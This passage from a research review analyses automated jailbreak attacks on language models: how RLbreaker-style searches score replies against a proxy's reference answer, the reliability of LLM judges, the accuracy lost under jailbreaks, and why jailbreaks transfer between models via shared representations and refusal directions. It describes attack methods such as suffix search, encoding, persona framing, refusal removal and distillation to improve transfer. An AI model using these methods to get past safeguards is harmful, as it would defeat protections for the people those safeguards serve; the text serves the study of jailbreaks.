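These mismatches matter less if similarity is only used to guide the search. When Chen and colleagues changed the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80, the attack remained effective, as judged by GPT-4. Using a different encoder also made little difference. The threshold only decides when a training round ends, so a poorly chosen threshold can waste some training but doesn't directly inflate the results.

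Mohammedalamen and colleagues, by contrast, also used similarity to count successes. Their average scores show how high a target can start before any attack:

| Target | Plain requests | Better of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-aya | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, the attack raised average similarity by only 0.05, while the success rate more than doubled. All the averages are below the 0.7 needed for a success, so the success rate depends on how many individual replies reach that threshold, which an average does not show. For example, the best attack on Qwen3-4B had a slightly lower average than the best attack on Tiny-aya (0.65 against 0.68) but a slightly higher success rate.

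The starting scores also differ widely between targets, and success rates explain little of the difference. Plain requests succeeded about as often on Qwen3-4B as on Llama-3.2-1B, but their average similarity was much lower on Qwen3-4B. Because every success has a similarity between 0.7 and 1, the unsuccessful replies must average between 0.51 and 0.56 on Llama-3.2-1B and between 0.30 and 0.35 on Qwen3-4B. These ranges are rough because there were only 20 requests, but the gap between them is large.

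The likely reason is that the two models refuse differently. A refusal that restates the request and discusses the subject will be closer to a reference answer than a short "no". A score of 0.55 would therefore be a large improvement over an ordinary refusal on Qwen3-4B, but no improvement on Llama-3.2-1B. Attackers and researchers comparing attacks need to know what the target's ordinary refusals score before they can interpret the result.

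The refusal-word check that Mohammedalamen and colleagues added to their success measure reduces one of these errors. In the bread example, it would remove a refusal that includes a listed phrase, but not a reply that discusses bread in general terms without refusing. The list also includes the word "no", so a good recipe could fail because it contains "no kneading".

### Other comparisons of scores

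Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, used three similarity measures to score replies from models that take both pictures and text, without an attack and under each of three attacks. Average BLEU was 0.03 in all four conditions. METEOR, a related score that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, was 0.22 without an attack and 0.23 with each attack. The third measure was the cosine similarity between each question and its answer, calculated with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It was 0.84 in all four conditions.

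Kao and colleagues conclude that these measures don't reliably indicate whether a reply serves the request. The lack of change in the scores is weak evidence for this, because the attacks had little effect. On LLaVA, one of the open models they tested, a language-model judge counted 34% of plain requests as successful and 39% with the strongest attack, so even a perfect measure would have changed only slightly.

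CLIP scores varied by only about 0.05 around their average, although the judge accepted roughly a third of LLaVA's replies. If the scored replies were similar to the judged ones, the scores hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones. The CLIP measure also compares the answer with the question instead of a reference answer, so it mainly shows whether the reply stays on topic, which a refusal can also do.

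The BLEU figure fits the recipe example. Two long answers to an open question rarely share many four-word sequences, so nearly every reply scores close to zero. An attacker using BLEU would have very little variation in scores to learn from.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tested more directly whether the choice of score changes the outcome of an attack. They ran the same search against the small Llama 2 with four different scores and measured success with two separate judges. Both judges ranked the scores in the same order, from worst to best:

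1. A random number.
2. The share of the request's main words that appear in the reply.
3. The probability that the target begins with an agreeable opening, the goal used by GCG.
4. A rating of how harmful the whole reply is, from a small model trained on the ratings of three larger ones.

The second score resembles BLEU's p₁, except that it checks for words from the request instead of a reference answer. Its low rank supports the view that shared words are a poor guide, since a reply can use all the right words while declining. The third score uses only the opening of the reply and requires access to the target's token probabilities.

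Wu and colleagues did not test cosine similarity to a reference answer, so we don't know where it would rank among the scores they compared. Like their best score, it takes the whole reply into account and gives a graded result. But it measures closeness to one answer, whereas the trained model can give equally high ratings to several different ones. The best score had an advantage in the comparison, because it came from language models' ratings and the final judges were also language models trained for a similar task. A check by human readers, described below, makes it less likely that the attack merely satisfied the judges.

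### The case for similarity, and the case against judges

Cosine similarity has practical advantages despite these errors. A small encoder can score a reply quickly without a large model, and a fixed encoder always gives the same text the same score. The score is also graded, and it can catch off-topic replies that a keyword list would miss. In the bread example, the instructions for changing a tyre contain no refusal and describe a method in detail, but they score only 0.55.

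A score can also guide a search despite errors that would spoil a success rate. If better replies usually score higher, an attacker who makes thousands of comparisons can still improve the attack. But a researcher who reports that an attack worked on 40% of requests needs every reply counted as a success to be a real answer. PAIR's results on Llama 2 show how badly similarity could fail as a measure of success.

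A language model could judge which attacks succeeded, but Mohammedalamen and colleagues rejected this option as unreliable. The most detailed evidence on the reliability of such judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four of them with human labels. The researchers used plain requests and four kinds of attack to collect replies from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated whether the model complied, so a reply could count as harmful even if the instructions it gave were wrong.

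For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 replies, half of which human labelers had marked harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges averaged 57% accuracy according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy depended on the model under attack as well as the judge. On replies to plain requests, the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

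A judge might rank replies correctly but set the threshold for success in the wrong place. The researchers tested for this with AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. JailJudge, one of the four judges, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack. Changing its threshold would therefore help little, and its scores would have been a poor guide for a search through these replies.

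Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, three judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%.

#### How false positives inflate success rates

A judge's errors matter most when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, and an attacker gets only harmless replies in 100 attempts at a request, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The request then counts as a success although the target never complied.

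Best-of-N is especially prone to false positives because it sends many randomly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false positives by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people also rated harmful. If an attack's reported success rate is 80% and the judge's precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate.

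The correction is approximate. It assumes each request's success depends on a single accepted reply, but an attack may have produced several. If each accepted reply has a 22% chance of being harmful and the chances are independent, five accepted replies give a 71% chance that at least one is harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several accepted replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. The correction also leaves out successes the judge missed.

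The study found that human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed, which suggests that some searches improve their scores without making the replies more harmful. But people rated only replies that a judge had already accepted, so a search could still have produced more accepted replies while the share of them that was harmful stayed the same.

#### Are judges really no better than a coin flip?

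The way the researchers chose replies for labelling also limits the main finding. They first scored every reply with a version of StrongREJECT, a small model trained to rate harm from 0 to 1, and had people label only those scoring above 0.5. This saved labour, since most replies to attacks are obvious refusals. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 selected replies (22%) as harmful, so StrongREJECT had accepted many harmless ones. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Because the sample leaves out most of the easy cases, it can't be used to measure how well the other judges would have done on all replies.

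A judge could be much less accurate on difficult replies than on a typical set. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 800 are plain refusals that the judge classifies correctly. If it is right on only half of the other 200, which are harder to classify, its overall accuracy is still 90%, even though it is close to useless on those 200.

Wu and colleagues found much better agreement with human readers. Two people assessed 200 replies from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B without knowing the automatic scores. The HarmBench classifier, one of the four judges that had done badly, agreed with them on 94.5% and 91.5% of replies, and they agreed with each other on 95.0%. About 70% of the replies were successes, so a judge that marked every reply a success would also have agreed fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was still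 0.87 and 0.79.

How the replies were selected probably explains much of the contrast, since Wu and colleagues took one reply per request without first removing those that another judge had rejected. The attacks may also matter, because Wu and colleagues' attack makes small changes to the wording of a request, whereas some of those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* add strings of odd characters that can make the target produce garbled text. The human readers also had different instructions, with one group looking for compliance and the other for replies that were harmful and could be acted on.

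Judges can disagree for this last reason even when none is wrong. Wu and colleagues noticed that Gemma-3-12B often complied with a request but gave few details. The HarmBench classifier tended to accept such replies because the model had engaged with the request, while StrongREJECT gave them low scores because they were not very useful.

The doubts about judges also affect the evidence against similarity, which relies on GPT-4's verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test GPT-4. Chen and colleagues took their instructions for the model from earlier work that had found its verdicts closer to human labels than other measures were. Its verdicts also varied too much between attacks to be guesses. A judge that guessed would have accepted about the same share of every attack's replies, but on Llama 2 GPT-4 accepted 0.9% of PAIR's and 52.5% of RLbreaker's. It may still have been more lenient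 toward some styles of reply, such as the dialogues that RLbreaker's prompts sometimes produce. Human labels for a sample of each attack's replies, including those GPT-4 rejected, would show how much of the gap between similarity and success comes from the judge.

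## What a proxy's answers pass on to the attack

If the attacker scores replies by their similarity to a proxy's answer, any defect in that answer becomes part of the search's goal. A bad reference answer can therefore distort the search, while a judge's errors distort the count of successes.

### What the score can influence

In RLbreaker, the target never sees the reference answer, and the reference answer affects the attack only through the reward. The reference answer can therefore only favour some of the replies the target can give over others.

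The score can favour a topic, a format such as numbered steps, or a level of detail, because all of these affect an embedding. It can also favour a mistake that is large enough. If the reference recipe for sourdough describes a flatbread, replies about flatbread will outscore correct ones. If it only gives the wrong oven temperature, replies with and without the error will score almost the same, so the search will not favour either.

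The score cannot supply knowledge that the target lacks. A cooking assistant that never learned how a sourdough starter works won't learn it from a similarity score of 0.6, and the search may settle on a confident guess. The score also doesn't make the target more willing to answer in general. The search finds prompts that the target will answer but doesn't change the target's weights, so the target will still refuse the same request when it is asked plainly.

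A reply on the right topic may contain little of use. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested harmful requests written in unusual scripts, such as Arabic in Latin letters. Of the 12,000 replies, 548 addressed a harmful request, and a second model checked these for specific, usable harmful content. Counting all 548 as harmful would have overstated the harm nearly fivefold.

### When the reference model refuses

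RLbreaker's reward is based on the assumption that the reference answer addresses the question. A reference answer that is a refusal can inflate the success rate, a problem Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn about in their own references.

The invented three-number embeddings from the bread example show how. Each column below uses a different text as the reference answer:

| Target's reply | Reference is a recipe | Reference is a flat refusal | Reference is a refusal that discusses bread |
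|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but different recipe | 0.79 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Refusal that discusses bread | 0.79 | 0.32 | 1 |

When the reference is a refusal, a matching refusal gets a perfect score and the recipe scores below the 0.7 threshold. The attack then ends its round at a refusal and rewards the policy for it.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues' keyword check catches only refusals that use a listed phrase. With 20 requests, each refusal it misses adds five percentage points to the success rate. The check also can't change the result for the recipe, which fails on similarity.

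The check may not protect training either, because the continuous reward in the paper's appendix doesn't use keywords and depends on the best match in a group of requests. If one reference in the group were a refusal, the agent could earn a high reward for any rewrite, even against a target that refused everything.

An "uncensored" model may refuse because of its training data. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 500 sampled responses from each of ten training datasets for refusal phrases. The two datasets labelled as toxic averaged 96.5 matches, compared with 58 for the seven ordinary ones. The one dataset labelled as having its refusals removed had no matches.

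Editing a model's weights to remove refusals doesn't always work either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested several such edits on ten open models, using 972 harmful prompts. One edit left a Gemma 4 model refusing more often than the original. Refusal rates measured by keyword search differed from those based on the verdicts of WildGuard, an automatic judge, by an average of 7 percentage points per model, so a keyword search can't reliably confirm that a proxy has stopped refusing.

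Refusals are probably the easiest defect to fix in reference answers. RLbreaker's training set has 208 questions with one stored answer each, few enough for a person to read.

### When the reference answer is wrong or thin

An attacker who has a proxy that answers everything still has a reason to attack the target, which can give better answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that unaligned open models are freely available but less capable than the leading closed models. Yet a similarity score is highest when the target's reply matches the proxy's, and a perfect match would give the attacker nothing new.

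Suppose the reference answer is a bread recipe with little detail, and its invented embedding is (3, 1, 0) for topic, method and refusal. A complete recipe at (3, 3, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to it. A vague reply at (6, 1, 0), that is about bread but gives almost no method, scores 0.99, so the search would keep the prompt that produced it.

RLbreaker's reference model has only 7 billion parameters, and some of its targets are much larger, so a target could easily know more than the model that sets the standard. (Chen and colleagues call the reference model an unaligned Vicuna-7b, but their citation leads to an uncensored version of WizardLM, another model of that size.)

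Their results hint at this problem. GPT-4 accepted every reply that RLbreaker obtained from Vicuna-7b and from Mixtral, but average similarity was 0.815 for Vicuna-7b and only 0.748 for the larger Mixtral. The score may partly measure whether two models write alike. But the rival attack GPTFUZZER averaged lower on Vicuna-7b (0.737) than on Mixtral (0.786), even though GPT-4 accepted more of the Vicuna replies. The prompts also differed between targets, so these averages can't show whether similar writing raises the score.

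A reference answer can also be wrong by design. Young describes a defence called decoy hardening, which makes most of a model's answers to hazardous requests false in case someone removes its refusals. Such a model would be a poor reference model, and the attacker might not notice, because its answers would look complete.

The proxy may also answer a milder question than the researchers intended. Mohammedalamen and colleagues give an example in which the request is for ways to teach children to access and use firearms. Llama-3.2-1B first refused flatly, with a similarity of 0.35. A later attempt reached 0.78 but still failed, and the final reply scored 0.93 and counted as a success. That reply is largely a gun-safety lesson, with advice for parents to check the law, judge the child's maturity, find a qualified instructor and store guns safely.

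A similarity of 0.93 suggests that Vicuna's reference answer was much the same. If so, the score worked as designed, and the attack steered the target toward a harmless reading of the request because the proxy's answer was based on that reading.

These defects do the most damage when similarity is also the measure of success, as it was here, because a bad reference can then both mislead the agent and hide the failure.

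### One stored answer among many

Scoring replies against a reference answer penalises other good answers, even when the reference is correct and detailed. Chen and colleagues argue that the references need not cover every good answer, because the attack uses them only to train its policy. This is reasonable if the scoring errors are random, since they would largely cancel out over many replies, but the argument is weaker if the errors are systematic. For example, if the proxy always writes short numbered lists and a particular rewrite leads the target to answer in dialogue, that rewrite will score poorly on every question, however good the content.

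Storing several answers and using a reply's highest similarity to any of them would reduce this bias. It would also make bad replies more likely to match a stored answer, and answers from a single proxy would probably share the same tendencies and gaps. Using several proxies would add variety, but each one's answers would need checking for refusals and mistakes.

### A willing target can still answer badly

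The problems so far come from the reference answer. The prompt that gets past the target's refusal can also make its reply poor, even when the target knows the answer.

An earlier study had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues repeated one of that study's examples, a request for dangerous instructions, GPT-4 complied but provided nothing useful. Its full replies contained generic steps such as planning, gathering materials and testing.

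To separate willingness from ability, they ran 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusal should not matter:

- They applied each jailbreak to 313 forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a version of Mixtral whose developers had trained away its safety behaviour. Their StrongREJECT judge scored the answers.
- They applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and sent them to GPT-4o. The questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects.

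The jailbreaks that most often drew replies without a refusal phrase from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin and lower test scores from GPT-4o.

This trend doesn't prove that getting past safety training makes a model less capable. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases, so they counted gibberish as a non-refusal. A jailbreak that scrambles a request could therefore both avoid refusal phrases and spoil the answer. On 1,361 replies that people had rated from 0 to 1, phrase searching overstated success by an average of 0.48. Jailbroken models can also answer well. With the best jailbreak for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models.

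#### Measuring the loss with known answers

A judge can rate how convincing an answer sounds without knowing whether it is right. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then attacked the models and checked their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs, so that the model's own safety training caused the refusals.

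The tests included 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 biology questions. The researchers defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. PAIR's tax, the share of that accuracy lost, was 91%, so the model would solve only about 8% of the problems it agreed to answer.

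Across the eight attacks, the losses varied widely:

- The highest tax in the study was 92%, in mathematics.
- On Claude 3.5 Haiku the tax reached 26%, although PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got answers to over 99% of the questions.
- An instruction that simply cancelled the instruction to refuse had no measurable cost. Fine-tuning the refusals away, or showing the model many example answers, cost little.

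Some attacks caused almost no loss of accuracy, which shows that the model still had its original ability. Something about the prompts in the more damaging attacks interfered with its use of that ability. Attacks that got past refusal about equally often could differ greatly in how much they reduced accuracy, so an attack's success rate was not a reliable guide to the loss.

PAIR's result is surprising because Souly and colleagues had named PAIR as one of the few effective jailbreaks. One explanation is that their judge rewarded specific and convincing answers, and a wrong answer can be both. Another is that PAIR rewrites the request, which can ruin a maths problem but may do little harm to a general how-to question. But details lost in rewriting are unlikely to explain everything. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP to preserve the core of each question, and it still reduced the model's accuracy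 on the hardest maths problems by more than 40%.

Cosine similarity would probably miss many of these errors. In one of the study's examples, a jailbroken model explained a word problem about two workers' earnings in detail but got 7 instead of 20. A correct solution would have the same subject and format and most of the same steps, so the two embeddings could be very close.

#### Do stronger models lose less?

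Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model as for an 8-billion-parameter one. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion with newer models. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning.

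The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, and stronger models were better at decoding it. None needed a second model to rewrite each question, as PAIR does. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each jailbreak, which lowers the measured loss.

Some loss remained on harder tasks. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

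When an attack scores responses against a proxy's reference answer, the proxy's limits matter more as the target gets stronger. If a jailbroken target can still give an expert answer, a small proxy's answer is a worse standard to score it against, and the attack may reject the response the attacker wanted.

*The Jailbreak Tax* tests eight attacks, but none of them scores replies against a proxy's answer, so its figures don't show how much RLbreaker would reduce accuracy. RLbreaker leaves the question unchanged, which may preserve the details. But it surrounds the question with framing text, and Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as jailbreaks added more text.

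### Copied content and shared weakness

Saying that a proxy's unsafe behaviour "carries over" to the target could mean that the attack copies content. The target's replies come to resemble the proxy's in topic, format and detail because the attacker selected them for it. The two models don't need to share a weakness, since the search runs on the target and keeps whatever works there.

Transfer could also mean that the models share a weakness, so a prompt developed on one gets past the other's refusal. This kind of transfer doesn't require a reference answer, and the two models may give quite different answers once they comply.

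On content, attacks such as RLbreaker support only the limited claim that the attack takes its standard for a good answer from the proxy. Copying the proxy's behaviour into the target would require changing the target's weights, for example by fine-tuning it on the proxy's answers, which an attacker who can only send messages can't do.

Two models that learned from similar text may write similar recipes without any steering, so high similarity alone does not show that content was copied. A better test would be to attack the same target twice, using reference answers from a different proxy each time. If the replies moved toward the proxy that supplied the references, the references must have shaped them. An ordinary transfer attack would instead test for a shared weakness, as long as nobody used the target's replies to improve the prompts.

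## Why a prompt that works on the proxy can work on the target

Two models may share a weakness because their developers trained them in similar ways and left similar gaps. Different models may also come to represent text alike, so the same wording misleads them.

### Two gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two flaws in safety training, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

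Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and these objectives compete. Suppose a prompt tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The phrase is harmless, so instruction training favours writing it, and a refusal would then be an unlikely continuation. When researchers replaced the phrase with "Hello!" on GPT-4, the attack stopped producing harmful answers. Another attack set rules about wording that excluded the usual refusal phrases, and it failed on every request when the researchers reversed the rules.

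Mismatched generalisation occurs because pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training. Large models learn to read Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but their safety training probably includes few encoded requests. A model may therefore follow an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English.

Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests that Wei and colleagues took or adapted from developers' own safety tests. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3, all from 2023. The researchers argue that making models larger won't fix either flaw, and that the second may get worse as models learn to understand more kinds of input.

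Most developers use similar training stages, so both flaws could explain why jailbreaks transfer. But two models can share a type of weakness without being vulnerable to the same prompt. The second flaw also depends on what the model is able to do. A small proxy that can't read Base64 would reply to an encoded prompt with nonsense, so an attacker might discard a prompt that would have worked on a larger target. The two flaws also aren't enough to predict which pairs of models will share a particular jailbreak.

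### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell and colleagues looked for such a predictor in 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and the StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1.

The researchers summarised the ten scores as *jailbreak strength*, which is their mean, and *jailbreak success*, which is the highest score. If a prompt gets nine refusals that score 0 and one answer that scores 0.9, its strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9. Large differences between answers were common, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

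The study also measured how similarly two models represent text. The researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the last token of each, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then compared these neighbours between the two models. They couldn't compare the activations directly because the two models' lists of numbers may differ in length, and the positions in one list don't correspond to those in the other.

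If a link runs from an instruction to each of its nearest neighbours, the similarity of two models is:

similarity = number of links found in both models / number of links found in at least one

Here is an invented example with four instructions and one neighbour for each:

| Instruction | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Bake a cake | Bake a cake |
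| Bake a cake | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| Change a tyre | Clean an oven | Clean an oven |
| Clean an oven | Change a tyre | Bake a cake |

Model A places oven cleaning nearest to another maintenance job, while model B places it nearest to baking. Three of the five distinct links appear in both models, so their similarity is 0.6.

In the study, a similarity of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 of an instruction's 100 neighbours on average. Angell and colleagues rarely found a higher value. If the neighbours were unrelated, the models would share only about one.

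### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

For each pair of models, the researchers tested whether a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. They counted a prompt as successful if its best answer scored at least 0.5. They measured the prediction with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random prompt that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a random one that failed. The twenty models gave 380 source-target pairs, which the researchers reduced to 190 by averaging the two directions.

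No highly similar pair showed weak transfer by this measure. Transfer varied widely among less similar pairs, and some had high AUROC values, so two models can share jailbreaks without being very similar in this sense. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that group had only six models, or 15 pairs.

A high AUROC doesn't mean that most jailbreaks transfer. Suppose only ten of 10,000 prompts work on the target, and they are the ten strongest on the source. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but 990 of the 1,000 strongest prompts on the source would fail on the target.

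The prompts also came from a fixed collection, so nobody had developed them on the source model. This part of the study shows that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same prompts, but not that a prompt optimised on one will work on the other.

Angell and colleagues measured similarity using harmless instructions so that refusals would not affect the result. The measure therefore reflects how similarly two models process ordinary text, and two models could score highly on it but refuse different requests. Models from one family often share training data and may also have had similar safety training, so the correlation can't separate the effect of processing text similarly from the effect of refusing similarly. Separating them would require comparing models with different kinds of safety training. The researchers also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the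 relationship look stronger than it would with new models.

### Training the proxy on harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made three source models more like their targets. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another's answers. The student was the source model and the teacher was the target:

- Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B.
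- Llama-3.2 3B learned from Qwen-2.5 7B.
- Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B.

The researchers trained each student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the student from losing its safety training, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to harmful requests to the training data. They never sent the teacher a harmful request.

Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma-Qwen pair, so the models went from sharing about 44 of 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation between models of the same family barely changed similarity.

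The researchers then selected the prompts from the fixed collection that were strong on the student, using strength thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, and averaged their success on the teacher. The average rose for all three pairs at every threshold. Since the teacher had not changed, the student had become a better guide to which prompts would work on the teacher.

In a second test with new prompts, the researchers ran a version of GCG, the suffix search, on each student before and after distillation. Suffixes developed on the distilled student worked better against the teacher at every threshold than those developed before distillation.

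This is the best causal evidence that making a proxy more like the target helps an attack transfer. The student learned nothing directly about which harmful requests the teacher refused, so it did not need to copy the teacher's refusals to become a better proxy. The result also supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that their suffixes transferred well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had trained on ChatGPT's replies.

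Another possible explanation is that the extra refusals made the students harder to jailbreak, so only unusually powerful prompts passed the strength threshold. Those prompts might work better against any target. Training a student on the same refusals but a third model's harmless answers would help test this.

The instructions used to measure similarity came from Alpaca, which also supplied the 52,000 training instructions, so part of the increase in similarity may be specific to text the students were trained on. Similarity and transfer also changed differently during training, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer.

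*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the study's published version, presents transfer as a consequence of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". The experiments support a role for representations but give less reason to dismiss safety training as a factor, because the study did not measure how similarly the models refuse.

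*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks that directly alter a language model's internal activations jailbroke the models they were made for but did not transfer to others. A text prompt can at least be sent to another model unchanged, whereas a change to one model's activations may mean nothing in another. In models that take both pictures and text, these attacks did transfer when the models' representations were sufficiently aligned. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses this to explain why jailbreaks hidden in images often fail to transfer between such models. Each model converts images into activations with its own component, so an altered image behaves more like an internal attack than like a text prompt.

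### What refusal looks like inside a model

Similar representations would help a jailbreak transfer only if they affected how the models refuse. In open chat models, researchers have linked refusal to a direction in activation space, which is a pattern of changes across an activation's numbers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated:

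refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The researchers computed the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, then chose the version that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction from a model's activations made the model answer many harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

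The direction does not account for every refusal. Removing it from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave an attack success rate of 79.9% without the standard system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

They examined one GCG-style suffix on one small Qwen model. The suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. It also drew the model's attention away from the harmful request. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens.)

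#### Does the refusal direction predict transfer?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

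For each combination, they measured how far the suffix pushed the model's activation away from the refusal direction. If a request alone had a value of 8 along that direction and adding the suffix reduced it to 2, the push would be 6. Suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often on all four models. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were about 3.6 times as high on Llama 3.2 and 35 times as high on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation on any model.

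These results concern transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. When suffixes were transferred from Llama to Qwen, a larger push was again associated with success. In the opposite direction, too few suffixes worked to reveal a significant relationship.

The researchers also changed GCG so that its search favoured suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% of combinations, while two other settings lowered it. This is modest evidence that a larger push makes a suffix more likely to succeed, but it too comes from a single model.

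#### Recognising harm and refusing

Later work separates recognising that a request is harmful from refusing it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal just after it, where the model is about to reply. They found that successful attacks affected the two signals differently:

| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
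|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The PAIR result fits poorly with the simplest account, in which a jailbreak works by switching off the refusal direction. The harmfulness signal also returned while the models were answering the persona and PAIR prompts, after they had begun to comply.

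Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found much the same pattern as in the persona row. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and put both into the same roleplay. The models' activations still distinguished the harmful request from the harmless one at the request itself, but less so just before the answer began. Reversing selected internal changes caused by the roleplay restored refusals, which is evidence that those changes helped cause compliance.

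The decision to refuse also seems to be detectable in a model's activations before the model writes anything. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models and could predict from the middle layers whether a prompt was a type that calls for refusal. Their labels came from the type of prompt, so the classifiers may partly detect harmfulness rather than the decision to refuse.

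Nearly all this evidence comes from within individual models. Arditi and colleagues found a separate direction in each of their 13 models, and Chua and colleagues did the same in five model families. Chua and colleagues write that the directions "transfer", but they mean that the same procedure finds a similar structure in each family. They did not use a direction from one model in another. Chowdhury and colleagues measured their signals separately in three families, and Collu and colleagues trained new classifiers for each model.

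These studies show that many models organise refusal in similar ways, but they do not show that a given prompt affects the signals in two models in the same way. Of the work discussed here, only the small comparison between Llama and Qwen links the refusal direction to transfer between models.

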